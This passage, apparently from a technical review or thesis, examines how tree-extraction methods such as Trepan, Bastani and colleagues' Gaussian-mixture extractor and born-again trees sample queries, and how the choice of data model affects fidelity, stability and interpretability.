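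Of the inputs that fail the test, 68% should meet exactly three conditions, but only 12.5% of the generated ones do. DrawInstance therefore produces too few inputs that only just pass or only just fail.

When the tree and the network disagree, it is often on these borderline inputs. Suppose the network returns "healthy" when at least five of the ten conditions hold, and Trepan has chosen a test that requires only four. The tree labels every input on the passing branch healthy, so it is wrong about the 25% there that meet exactly four conditions. In a sample from DrawInstance, it would appear to be wrong about only 1.6%. Since Trepan ranks nodes by their share of disagreements, it would give this node about a sixteenth of its correct score and might never expand it. Real training examples at the node would reveal some of the errors, but they have little influence when generated inputs far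 outnumber them.

Local data models can make this worse. As Craven describes it, a local model appears to replace the distributions of all the features, including those in earlier tests, and DrawInstance then applies the same constraints again. For example, if two independent features are each present half the time and a test passes when either is present, one third of the inputs that pass have both. With the original marginals, DrawInstance gives both features to half of its queries. With a local model, it gives both to two thirds, because each feature is present in two thirds of the training examples that pass.

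Craven measured fidelity on real test cases, so his results already include any harm these errors caused. But all his experiments with query instances and m-of-n tests used this sampler, so we cannot tell from them how much better Trepan would have done with an exact one.

Rejection sampling would be exact for any fixed set of marginals. The m-of-n tests on a path share no features, so the sampler could handle each test separately. It would draw the test's features under their single-feature constraints and redraw them until the test had the required outcome. In the example with ten conditions, 83% of draws pass. An outcome with a probability of one in 32 would take 32 attempts on average, but none of the rejected draws would need a call to the network. The added time would often be acceptable, since Craven's analysis shows that Trepan's running time depends mainly on the search for m-of-n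 tests.

### Alternatives to independent marginals

Even an exact sampler would draw from a model that treats the features as independent. The real unlabelled inputs that Craven suggests contain the true dependencies between features. They would also make DrawInstance unnecessary, since Trepan could pass them down the tree and keep those that reach the node. This would preserve the borderline cases in their true proportions.

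Craven also allows for more sophisticated, domain-specific models. A model of DNA, for example, might make each letter depend on the letters before it. His six classification experiments used only the default marginals or simpler models, so they do not show how much a more sophisticated one would help.

A model that includes links between features makes the constraints harder to apply. With independent marginals, requiring cholesterol above 200 doesn't affect how the patient's other features are drawn. If the model links cholesterol to age, the same requirement changes which ages are likely, so the sampler has to update the age distribution before drawing from it. A mixture of simple Gaussian distributions, which Bastani and colleagues chose as their data model, can keep this calculation manageable.

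## What happened when Trepan's data model was removed

Craven tested Trepan's data model by simplifying or removing parts of it and extracting new trees from the networks in his six classification tasks. He compared the full algorithm with three variants:

- one kept a single global data model for the whole tree, with no local models;
- one drew its queries uniformly from the whole input space;
- one used no query instances and learned only from the training examples, after the network had relabelled them.

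Each variant grew trees of up to 31 internal nodes, and Craven measured fidelity on held-out real cases after each new node. He published the results as graphs, with almost no exact figures.

The variant with one global model produced nearly the same curves as full Trepan on all six tasks. The curves for the other two variants were clearly different on some tasks. The "generated" column in the table estimates what share of the root's sample in full Trepan was query instances, assuming the minimum sample of 10,000 and the data splits of Craven's main experiments.

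| Task | Records | Generated | Fidelity with uniform queries | Fidelity with no query instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 98% | considerably lower | lower |
| Promoters | 468 | 96% | no considerable drop | lower |
| Voting | 435 | 96% | no considerable drop | about the same |
| Telephone | 2,686 | 78% | considerably lower | higher |
| NETtalk | 5,438 | 56% | considerably lower | lower |
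| Protein coding | 20,000 | 0% | no considerable drop | about the same |

Uniform queries did the most harm on the telephone task, where Trepan used its tests on regions that contain few real cases. This can easily happen on NETtalk, whose inputs are windows of seven characters, each a letter or a blank, so there are 27⁷, or about 10.5 billion, possible windows. The data set has 5,438 examples, and only about one in 200 batches of 10,000 uniform queries would contain any of them. Sampling from the marginals also produces many nonsense windows, but it makes "e" more common than "q". On promoters, uniform queries probably did little harm because the four DNA letters are about equally common in the bacterium concerned, so the marginals are close to uniform.

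Craven did not report fidelity on uniformly drawn inputs, where the uniform variant might have done better than full Trepan.

Without query instances, the heart-disease and promoter trees often became less faithful as they grew. Some stopped growing early because a small tree already fitted all the training examples. On NETtalk, fidelity did not fall with size, but it was consistently lower than with queries. Craven attributed the lack of difference on protein coding to its very large training set. That explanation can't apply to voting, which has only 435 records. A more likely explanation is that the voting networks were easy to imitate. Even the C4.5 trees, which never used the networks, may have agreed with them as often as Trepan's trees did.

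The experiment covered only six tasks, which Craven had picked because networks beat tree learners on them. He reported no significance tests for the curves. Every data model he tested, including the uniform one, drew each feature independently.

### The telephone result

On the telephone task, leaving out the query instances more than halved the disagreements between Trepan's trees and the oracle. The trees agreed with the oracle on 89.3% of test cases when Trepan used query instances and on more than 95% when it didn't.

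Craven's explanation is that his data model ignored the many known dependencies among the task's 23 features and so produced misleading samples. The uniform variant's result fits this explanation, since fidelity was highest when Trepan used only real cases, lower when it added inputs drawn from the marginals, and lowest when it drew the added inputs uniformly.

However, leaving out the query instances also gave each node a much smaller sample, which makes the search for m-of-n tests stop sooner, and removed the errors that DrawInstance makes below an m-of-n test. Craven could have separated these effects by shuffling each column of the training data before the network relabelled it. That would break the dependencies between columns without changing the number of examples or involving DrawInstance. Other researchers would struggle to run this test because the telephone data were proprietary,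 which is also why Craven left the telephone tree out of his appendix.

Craven suggested using a Bayesian network as the data model for such tasks. A Bayesian network specifies how each feature depends on a few others, so an engineer could build the known dependencies into it. He left adapting Trepan's sampler to such a model for future work.

The telephone result also helps to explain why local models made no difference. Craven suggested that the local models may not have described the data better than the global one, or that a better description may not improve the tree. If he was right about the telephone task, the second explanation can't apply there, because real examples contain all the dependencies and gave much better trees.

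### How independent queries can favor the wrong test

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1. In the real data, a, b and c always have the same value. That value and d are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network outputs the shared value when a, b and c agree, and outputs d when they don't.

A single unit can compute this by returning 1 if a + b + c + 2d is at least 3. If the correct label always equals a, the unit classifies every real case correctly, so no one could tell from its accuracy on the training data that it gives d twice the weight of any other feature.

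On real data, a tree with a single test on *a* always agrees with the network, while a tree that tests only *d* agrees half the time.

Trepan's marginals are exactly right, since every feature is 1 in half of cases. But when Trepan draws the features independently, a, b and c agree in only a quarter of the queries, and the network outputs d for the other three quarters. The output equals d in 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5% of queries, and equals a in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. The output is 1 in half of the queries, so its entropy before the split is 1 bit. Testing d reduces this to 0.544 bits, and testing a reduces it to 0.954 bits.

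| Root test | Information gain on queries | Fidelity on queries | Fidelity on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.046 bits | 62.5% | 100% |
| d | 0.456 bits | 87.5% | 50% |

Trepan would choose d. Drawing more queries would only make that choice more certain, because the problem is in the data model.

The root's sample also includes real training examples, on which *a* predicts the output perfectly. But *a* would win only if these made up more than a third of the sample, or over 3,300 examples if the minimum is 10,000. By the estimates above, they made up about 22% of the sample on the telephone task and about 2% on heart disease.

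A user can detect this kind of failure by comparing the tree's fidelity on query instances (87.5% here) with its fidelity on held-out real cases (50%). Trepan already uses real validation cases to choose the size of its tree, and a user could use the same cases to decide whether to include query instances at all. On the telephone task, the user would probably have chosen the better tree this way.

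### Perfect fidelity with an irrelevant test

In the same example, local data models can correct the tree's predictions without correcting its root. Suppose Trepan uses only single-feature tests and has chosen d for the root. Among the training examples on each branch, a, b and c are still 1 half the time, so local models there would be the same as the global one. On the branch where d is 1, the network outputs 0 only when a, b and c are all 0, which happens in one query in eight. Tests on a, b and c are equally good here, so suppose Trepan picks a.

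Every training example with a = 0 also has b = 0 and c = 0. A local model at the node where a = 0 therefore generates only inputs with all three equal to 0, and the network labels all of them 0. At the node where a = 1, the network labels everything 1. The same happens on the other side of the tree, where d is 0. The finished tree has three tests and 100% fidelity on real data.

With only the global model, Trepan would still draw b and c independently at the node where d = 1 and a = 0. The network would output 1 for three quarters of those queries, so Trepan would label the node 1. After three tests, the tree would still predict d for every input, and it might need seven tests to reach 100%.

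The three-test tree from the local models still has d at its root, where a reader would expect to find the most important feature. But on real data, changing d never changes the network's output. The two branches below d contain the same test on a and give the same answers, so the root test doesn't affect the tree's answers. Trepan's final simplification leaves the root test in place because it removes a subtree only if all its leaves have the same label. High fidelity, even on real cases, therefore does not show that the features a tree tests are the ones the network's predictions depend on.

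Local models help much more in this example than they did in Craven's experiments, and m-of-n tests may be one reason. A test on a alone determines b and c completely. Suppose the root test were instead 2-of-{a, x, y}, where x and y are unrelated coin flips. In 75% of the real cases that pass, a, b and c are all 1. A local model would draw b and c independently, each with a 75% chance of being 1, so 37.5% of its queries would be impossible inputs in which b and c disagree, compared with 50% under the global model.

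### What networks do with unfamiliar inputs

Unnatural queries cause a problem when people have to answer them. In 1992, Lang and Baum reported a failed attempt to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by having people answer an algorithm's membership queries. A typical query was a random-looking blur somewhere between a 5 and a 7, and people couldn't label such images reliably.

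A trained network gives a label to a blur just as it does to a clear digit, so the user of a tree extractor gets no warning that a query is unrecognizable. This leaves open how useful the labels for such queries are.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied the same problem in a popular measure of feature importance. The method shuffles one feature's values among the examples and records how much the model's error rises. Like Trepan's sampling, shuffling preserves the feature's marginal distribution but breaks its links with the other features. If the features include sex and pregnancy, the method evaluates the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

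The test used data from a formula that added up ten features with known weights, two of them strongly correlated. Each simulation trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 examples, and the results were averaged across simulations. Shuffling made the two correlated features look more important than three others with the same weight, and often more important than one whose weight was 20% larger. When the features were independent, the ranking was correct. Linear models ranked the features correctly in both cases because their predictions follow the same linear formula away from the training data.

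In another simulation, only one of two correlated features affected the outcome. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks, each with 20 hidden units, and compared their predictions. The predictions varied much more in regions far from the training data. Two networks that are almost interchangeable on real cases could therefore produce very different trees if most of the queries are unrealistic. In the four-input example, a unit that returns 1 when a + b + c is at least 2 would match the original unit on every real case. It ignores d, so a tree built from independent queries to it would never have d at the root.

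This does not make a network's answers to strange queries wrong. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), a revised version of the same paper, distinguishes between using a model to learn about the world and a "model audit", which only summarises what a fixed model does. Tree extraction is usually an audit. If a network gives a diagnosis for pregnant men, that diagnosis is part of the function the network computes, and a tree that reproduces it is faithful to the network. Whether anyone needs that part described depends on the application. But a test in the tree that reflects only the network's behavior on impossible patients would mislead a researcher who hopes, as Craven did, to find a new medical relationship there.

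One remedy they recommend is to draw a feature's new values from its distribution given the other features. This avoids impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, but it requires a model of how the features depend on one another, and that model is often hard to fit.

A data model also doesn't make feature importance easy to read. In the four-input example, shuffling a alone would change the network's output in 25% of real cases, because a would often disagree with b and c. If the new values of a had to be consistent with b and c, a could never change, so its importance would be zero. The same is true of b and c, although the three together determine the output in every real case. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling correlated features together to reveal their joint importance. Shuffling a, b and c as a block changes the output in 50% of cases, while shuffling d changes it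 in none. A user could run this check on a tree's root feature before concluding that the feature matters.

### When unusual queries are useful

It can also be useful to know how a network handles inputs that the data do not contain. Suppose a, b and c are three sensors that measure the same thing, so that a machine can keep working if one fails. When one does fail and gives the opposite reading, the network ignores the two working sensors and outputs d. An engineer would want to know this before it happened, but a tree with a single test on a would not show it, even though the tree has perfect fidelity on the existing data.

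The next table compares four trees from this example. Each feature equals 1 half the time, so independent sampling and uniform sampling are the same here.

| Tree | Tests | Fidelity on real data | Fidelity on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| d only | 1 | 50% | 87.5% |
| a only | 1 | 100% | 62.5% |
| d, then a on both branches | 3 | 100% | 62.5% |
| Full tree | 7 | 100% | 100% |

The full tree matches the network on all 16 possible inputs, so its fidelity is 100% whatever the distribution. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes methods that require such exact agreement. According to the survey, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest can be converted into the smallest single decision tree that makes identical predictions. But even that tree may be too large to read. If the user can accept only one test in this example, choosing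 between a and d means deciding which inputs matter more.

Someone who has access to a model but not to its training data may have to use artificial queries. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (2019) addresses this situation, aiming to build a second classifier that imitates the first over the whole input space. Since the training data are unknown, their distribution can't be estimated from them. *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) tries both uniform and standard normal queries, which require only a rough idea of each feature's range.

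These copies do not have to be readable. In *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026), some of the copies are neural networks, and the experiments use up to a million synthetic points. A large copy can learn how the original treats strange inputs and still have plenty of capacity left for ordinary ones. A tree limited to 31 tests does not have that spare capacity, so results from copying are weak evidence about which queries are best for a small tree.

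An engineer worried about sensor failure could take real cases, reverse one sensor reading in each, and extract a separate tree from the network's answers, without sampling the whole input space. These inputs are unusual, but they represent a specific event that could happen, whereas most uniform queries would combine many unlikely events.

Even with a perfect data model, Trepan would tend to neglect rare groups of real cases. If patients under 36 made up only 1% of the population, correcting every error among them could raise overall fidelity by at most one percentage point. Uniform sampling would generate more young patients, but many would have unrealistic combinations of symptoms. It would be better to restrict the data model to patients under 36 and extract a tree for that group alone. Trepan's sampler can already apply this restriction by treating the age limit like any other path constraint.

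The same approach could prepare a tree for a change in conditions, such as a hospital's move to a younger population, if the user can roughly describe the new population. Sometimes this is unnecessary. A tree that Craven extracted from an elevator controller still agreed with the controller about 90% of the time under new traffic patterns. For the hospital, changing only the age distribution is not enough if other features vary with age. The sampled young patients should also have the blood pressure and cholesterol of young people, but independent marginals estimated from the whole population would give them the values of much older patients.

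## Gaussian mixtures as the data model

A mixture model can capture the link between age and blood pressure in the hospital's patients. It describes them as members of several overlapping groups, each with its own typical values, so a younger group can have low blood pressure and low cholesterol while an older group has higher values of both. Bastani and colleagues published a tree extractor based on such a model in 2017 and last revised the paper in 2019. Like Trepan, the extractor draws new queries at every node and labels them with the opaque model. It uses only tests that compare one feature with a threshold, not m-of-n tests, and this restriction makes exact sampling easy.

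### Fitting and sampling the mixture

Each group, or component, is a Gaussian distribution. Component j has a weight φⱼ, which is the share of inputs it accounts for, and a mean μⱼᵢ and standard deviation σⱼᵢ for each feature i. Features are independent within a component, so the density of an input x is

p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ Πᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ²)

where N is the bell curve with the given mean and variance. Such Gaussians are called axis-aligned because each forms a cloud that is stretched only along the feature axes. The links between features come from having several clouds. A patient's age is evidence about which component the patient belongs to, and the component determines which blood pressures are likely.

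The learner fits the mixture to the training examples by expectation maximisation, which repeats two steps. It calculates the probability that each component produced each example, then re-estimates every component from the examples, weighted by those probabilities.

At a given node, the path constraints reduce to a lower limit sᵢ and an upper limit tᵢ for each feature, either of which may be infinite. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The learner first multiplies each component's weight by the probability that the component meets all the constraints:

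wⱼ = φⱼ Πᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

The algorithm divides each wⱼ by their total, which is the probability that an input reaches the node, and uses the resulting weights to pick a component at random. It then draws each feature from that component's bell curve, cut off at sᵢ and tᵢ (a truncated Gaussian). This procedure applies Bayes' rule, and its draws follow the fitted distribution exactly, unlike Trepan's draws below an m-of-n test. The paper mistakenly defines σ as the variance, but the formula needs the standard deviation.

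Suppose a mixture has two equally weighted components centred at (0, 0) and (4, 4), with unit variance in both features, and a node requires x₁ ≤ 1.

| Component | Original weight | Probability that x₁ ≤ 1 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred at (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.8413 | 0.998 |
| Centred at (4, 4) | 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.002 |

Nearly every query drawn from the mixture at this node has x₂ near 0. If the features were drawn independently from their marginals, the constraint on x₁ would not affect x₂, and half the queries would have x₂ near 4. If the network returns 1 whenever x₂ exceeds 2, it returns 1 for 2.4% of queries from the mixture but 50% from the marginals. A learner that used the marginals would treat the node as evenly mixed and add another test, although the node is almost pure.

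Trepan's local data models would also handle this case, because most training examples with x₁ ≤ 1 have x₂ near 0. But they are built from the few examples that reach a node, and they cannot help at the root. The mixture uses the whole training set at every depth. In the earlier example with four inputs, one component could cover the cases where a, b and c are all 0, and another the cases where they are all 1. The queries would then rarely mix 0s and 1s among these three inputs, and the learner would test one of them at the root instead of d.

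Independence within components limits what the mixture can represent. If two features rise together along a narrow diagonal band, the mixture needs a row of small components to cover it, and enough data to locate each one. A single Gaussian with correlated features could cover the band, but the probability that a sample meets the constraints would no longer be a product of per-feature probabilities. Bastani and colleagues named more expressive input distributions as a direction for future work.

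The learner splits the leaf with the highest gain first. In the 2017 formulation, the gain includes the probability of reaching the leaf. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer working paper on the same method by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, gives pseudocode that calculates the gain only from inputs at the leaf. As printed, the pseudocode would split a leaf with a gain of 0.15 that 5% of inputs reach before one with a gain of 0.10 that 40% reach, even though the second split matters more to overall fidelity.

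### The cost of rejection sampling

Rejection sampling would give the same distribution without these formulas, but it is as wasteful as searching through unlabelled inputs. To get 1,000 inputs at a node, it needs about 32,000 draws if one input in 32 reaches the node, and about ten million if one in 10,000 does. The direct method needs 1,000 draws in either case, plus a short calculation for each component.

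In a balanced tree, the saving is smaller than in these figures, because a learner could keep the 31,000 rejected inputs for the other nodes they belong to. It would then have about 1,000 inputs for each of 32 equally likely leaves. Rejection sampling becomes impractical mainly when the tree is unbalanced and has leaves that inputs rarely reach.

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with born-again trees, an older method by Breiman and Shang that originally made queries by altering real examples. For the comparison, the born-again algorithm drew from the same Gaussian mixture but used rejection sampling, so it obtained few new inputs deep in the tree. Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity at every size they tried, both for a forest that predicts diabetes and for a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. Because both methods sampled the same mixture, the comparison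 shows the value of more queries at deep nodes but doesn't test whether a better data model helps.

### Convergence to the exact greedy tree

With finitely many queries, the learner only estimates the gain of each test, so chance can affect which test it picks. Bastani and colleagues therefore define an exact greedy tree, T*, which the learner would grow if it could calculate every probability under the fitted mixture P without error. Their theorem states that for any ε and δ above zero, there is a number of queries per node, n, for which the extracted tree T satisfies

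Pr over x drawn from P of [T(x) = T*(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. In other words, with enough queries the two trees almost certainly agree on almost every input from the mixture.

The proof works down from the root. As n grows, the estimated gain approaches the true gain at all thresholds at once. If one threshold is strictly best, the estimated best threshold must approach it. The two trees then send nearly the same inputs to each child, where the same argument applies. Bastani and colleagues write out this step for a single feature and call the extension to several features straightforward.

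The theorem requires a density that is continuous, bounded and zero outside some finite region, which the learner can get by cutting off the Gaussians' far tails. It also requires a unique best test at each node. Bastani and colleagues consider exact ties very unlikely, but duplicated information produces them. When a, b and c always have the same value, tests on them have equal gain, and the learner can't determine which comes first, however many queries it makes. A near tie satisfies the assumption but may take a huge number of queries to resolve.

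The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a user cannot tell from it whether 1,000 queries per node are enough. In the working paper, Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for yes/no features and a tree large enough to reproduce the model on every possible input. The number of queries grows in proportion to 2^(d+3)/Δ², where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest advantage of the best choice over the next best. With 20 features, 2^(d+3) is about 8.4 million. Exponential growth is unsurprising given Angluin's result on identifying a single combination of features, but the bound is no practical help for a model with hundreds of features.

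More importantly, the extracted tree can converge to T* and still imitate the network poorly. A small T* may be too simple to match the network, or the greedy method may have chosen badly. T* also depends on P. If P treated the features in the four-input example as independent, the theorem would guarantee convergence to the misleading tree that tests only d. A guarantee about real inputs needs some limit on how far P is from their distribution.

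### Fidelity with and without queries

Bastani and colleagues also compared their trees with CART trees on several small public data sets. An earlier workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), describes the CART baseline as a tree trained on the original inputs with the opaque model's labels. Two rows of results are identical in both papers, so the later comparison almost certainly used the same baseline. The comparison therefore resembles Craven's test of Trepan without query instances. In the workshop paper, both kinds of tree had 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves).

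For classification, the table gives F1 scores, which are the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision here is the share of the tree's positive labels that match the opaque model's, and recall is the share of the model's positive labels that the tree reproduces. For regression, the table gives the mean squared difference between the tree's and the model's predictions, so lower is better. All figures are medians over 20 random splits of the data.

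| Data set | Measure | Neural network: extracted tree | Neural network: CART | Random forest: extracted tree | Random forest: CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Dermatology | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Car fuel economy | squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Student grades | squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

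The extracted trees did better in all ten comparisons. For the neural networks, the clearest gain in classification was on dermatology, where the extracted tree imitated the network almost perfectly. The gain on breast cancer was only 0.007, and the gain in the workshop paper was similarly small for networks that identify the origin of wines (0.913 against 0.905). The largest gain in F1 was for a forest on prostate cancer, but that data set has only 97 patients, so a few changed predictions could account for much of the gain. Bastani and colleagues report no measure of spread.

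On student grades, the trees imitated the forest far better than they imitated the network. Their squared error against the network was 4.27, which corresponds to a typical difference of about two grade points on a 20-point scale, compared with about 0.6 points for the forest. One possible reason is that a forest already consists of trees that test one feature at a time, while a network's output can slope in any direction.

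These results show that queries from a mixture are better than no queries on these tasks. Bastani and colleagues did not run their algorithm with independent marginals, so the results do not show whether the mixture is better than those. A mixture with one component would have been a simple control, since it treats all features as independent.

### Whether a second extraction gives the same tree

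If the convergence theorem describes what happens in practice, repeated extractions from one model should give more similar trees as n grows. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared every pair, counting corresponding nodes as equal only if they tested the same feature at the same threshold.

| Queries, n | Their trees | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
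| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The direct sampler made the trees much more repeatable, but increasing the number of queries tenfold, to 20,000, reduced the share of nodes that differed between two average runs only from 48% to 33%. The measure is strict because it counts two nearly equal thresholds as different, and one change near the root can alter everything below it.

Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, turned the problem around. Instead of fixing the number of queries, their learner keeps drawing until a second sample would probably lead to the same test. Let g be the observed difference in Gini impurity between the two best tests, and let v/n be the variance of that difference with n queries. A repeat sample has its own error of the same size, so the chance that it reverses the order is about

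p = Φ(−|g| √(n/2v))

The learner calculates p for every rival test and adds the results. If the sum exceeds a tolerance α, which they set at 0.1, it increases the sample to

n′ = n (z_α / z_p)²

where z_α and z_p are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α and p. Suppose there is one serious rival and p is 0.30 after 10,000 queries. Then z_p is 0.524 and z_α is 1.282, so the learner needs about 60,000. Halving the difference between the tests quadruples the number of queries, and a cap stops the search when two tests are nearly tied.

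The learner's data model resembles a Gaussian mixture with one small component for each training example. To make a query, it picks a training example and adds noise, sometimes moving a discrete value to a neighbouring category. This preserves the relationships between features because each query stays close to a real example. Below the root, the learner uses only the training examples that reached the node and checks that each query still meets the constraints on the path to that node.

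They applied the method to a random forest that detects severe depression from 88 survey answers, using data from 836 patients. With a cap of 1,000,000 queries per node, 92 of 100 trees had identical tests in their top four layers. At the fifth layer, there were ten different structures, and the most common occurred 68 times. Some nodes needed more than a million queries. The trees agreed with the forest about 90% of the time. Raising the cap from 100,000 to 1,000,000 made them more stable but didn't noticeably improve that agreement. Trees with different structures can therefore be equally faithful, and a user who checks only fidelity won't notice that the tests near the bottom are partly arbitrary.

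In a follow-up, *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) warn that many published trees of this kind may reflect the particular queries as much as the model. They accept such a tree as a replacement for the model, because the tree then makes the predictions itself, but they want a tree that explains the model to be reproducible. With a cap of 500,000 queries, the most common tree structure for the depression forest appeared in 86 of 100 runs.

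Zhou and colleagues also added a rule for when to stop splitting, which tests whether the forest's predictions at a node vary by more than the forest's sampling error. In 500 simulated data sets where the true relationship needed only one split, the rule allowed a split at the root in 497 and never allowed another. But the rule relies on a statistical theory of random forests, and they knew of few comparable results for other learners. A user extracting a tree from a neural network can use their test for choosing splits but can't use their stopping rule as it stands.

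More queries cannot remove every source of instability. A different set of patients might have produced a different forest, and so a different tree, but Zhou and colleagues did not examine this. At a deep node, even half a million queries made by altering the same few patients add no new patients.

### The diabetes model

The diabetes forest is a hard test for the mixture because it had 384 features, most of them yes/no records of diagnoses and prescriptions, and Bastani and colleagues had only 404 training patients. Each component of the mixture has a mean and a standard deviation for every feature, or 768 numbers in total, while the features form 73,536 pairs. A few components can describe broad groups of patients but not many of the specific links between diagnoses. Bastani and colleagues do not report how many components they used.

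A Gaussian is also an awkward model of a yes/no feature. If 10% of patients have a diagnosis, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 0.5 about 9% of the time, which is close. If 1% have it, the Gaussian exceeds 0.5 less than once in two million draws, so if a forest splits the feature at 0.5, almost no queries would fall on the side with the diagnosis. A separate component for those patients could fix this, but 1% of 404 is only four people. Consistent with this problem, the paper reports that "impaired fasting glucose" never appeared in trees for the main healthcare provider, where 1% of patients had the diagnosis, but did appear for a second provider, where 10% had it. The forest may simply have ignored such a rare feature, so we can't tell from the trees alone whether the mixture was the cause.

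Only 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, so Bastani and colleagues repeated the diabetic patients in the training data until the classes were balanced. They write in the working paper that they fitted the mixture to the same data as the forest. If that means the balanced data, they drew their queries from a distribution in which half the patients had diabetes, which could change which tests the tree uses and how it labels mixed leaves.

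The forest's high-risk and low-risk labels were poor. Their F1 score against the true diagnoses was only 0.24, and labelling every patient high risk would score about 0.21. But the forest ranked patients well. The working paper reports a 0.84 chance that it scored a randomly chosen diabetic patient above a randomly chosen patient without diabetes. When the working paper used this ranking measure for fidelity, with the forest's predictions in place of the diagnoses, the extracted tree scored 0.94, while neither a list of if-then rules nor an ordinary decision tree exceeded 0.87.

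### Whether people could read the trees

To test whether people could use these trees, Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Each answered five questions about a 31-node tree for the diabetes forest and five similar ones about a shorter rule list. The students had to say, for example, how the model would classify a certain patient or which patients a stop-smoking programme should target. They answered more accurately with the tree, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

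The students' main difficulty with the rule list was its order. For patients taking a certain arthritis medicine, only the first three rules matter, but many students also applied later ones. On the question about these patients, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching question about the tree. In a second part of the study, the students answered three questions about the cart-pole policy, using either a 15-node tree or a set of rules. They did at least as well with the tree, but the difference was not significant.

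The study compared trees with rules, not trees extracted using different data models, so it provides no evidence for Gaussian sampling. The questions also differed slightly between the two formats because each question had to have one correct answer. Reading a tree correctly helps only if the tree's answers are also true of the model. Bastani and colleagues used inputs drawn from the mixture to check four of the five diabetes questions against the forest. The tree matched the forest's answer on all four, and the rule list matched it on three.

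### Faults that the trees exposed

In the workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months and deliberately included a feature that gave the time until it returned. This feature appeared in all ten of the seven-node trees they extracted and was at the root of six. Because they knew about this flaw in advance, the experiment is a fair check that even a very small tree can expose a dominant error.

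Weaker effects are easier to miss in an extracted tree. They also extracted trees from ten forests that predicted student grades, and gender appeared in seven of the trees. The forests' average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 grade points in those seven cases and by 0.11 to 0.32 points in the other three. A feature's absence from a small tree therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores it. The differences in predictions may also overstate the effect of gender itself, because male and female students in the mixture may differ in other ways.

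Extracted trees also helped to compare neural networks. Of ten networks that predicted the origin of wines, five had F1 scores of at least 0.955 and the others scored 0.741 or less. The feature "chlorides" appeared in the top three layers of trees from the poor networks but not in those layers of trees from the good ones, a correlation that Bastani and colleagues call almost perfect. A developer could start by investigating that feature, although ten networks are too few to establish the cause of the poor scores.

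The diabetes tree contained a stranger pattern. For some patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it predicted low risk if they had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain or certain other conditions, and high risk otherwise. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the effect was present in both the data and the forest, so the extraction had not introduced it. A physician told them that these conditions have no known link to diabetes risk and suggested that patients with such diagnoses had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. Patients without such diagnoses might not have known they were at risk.

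For the working paper, Bastani and colleagues interviewed three physicians, who suggested that visits matter, and then checked this on 9,370 patients from 375 other providers. None of these patients' data had been used to build the tree. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those who had not visited their provider in the past year had diabetes more often than those who had visited once. The share rose again among those with more visits. This supports the physicians' suggestion, but it does not show that medical advice lowered the risk, because the researchers could not observe what the doctors had recommended. Whatever the explanation, a clinic that used the forest to decide who should receive preventive care could withdraw care from people whose risk was low only because they had been receiving it.

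## Queries from altered examples, evolutionary search and neural generators

A Gaussian mixture describes the data with a limited number of groups, so its queries lose any relationship between features that the groups do not capture. A learner can preserve more of these relationships by starting each query from a real record and changing it slightly.

### Swapping values between records

Breiman and Shang introduced born-again trees in 1996 as a way to represent a complex predictor, such as a neural network or an ensemble of trees, with a single tree. *A Comparison of Single Tree Models*, Jiang's 2022 master's thesis, follows their recipe for making queries. A program picks a real record at random and, half of the time, leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the value of one feature with that feature's value from another randomly chosen record. Jiang generated ten times as many records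 as the original data contained, because records beyond that number usually add no new splits.

Hooker and Mentch criticised this kind of shuffling, which can produce impossible examples such as a pregnant man. But each query has at most one altered feature, so most relationships between features are preserved. In the earlier four-input example, a, b and c always agree in real data, and the network outputs d whenever they disagree. They disagree in 19% of born-again queries, compared with 75% of queries drawn from independent marginals. A test on a matches the network on 91% of the born-again queries, while a test on d matches it on 59%, so the learner would put a (or b or c, which do equally well) at the root.

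The recipe does not aim queries at a particular node. The learner can discard inputs that miss the node, but this leaves few queries deep in the tree. That shortage limited born-again trees in Bastani and colleagues' comparison. The learner could also alter only the records that reach the node, but this soon runs out of new inputs. Nine records with 13 yes/no features give at most 126 different inputs, made up of the nine originals and 117 copies with one value changed.

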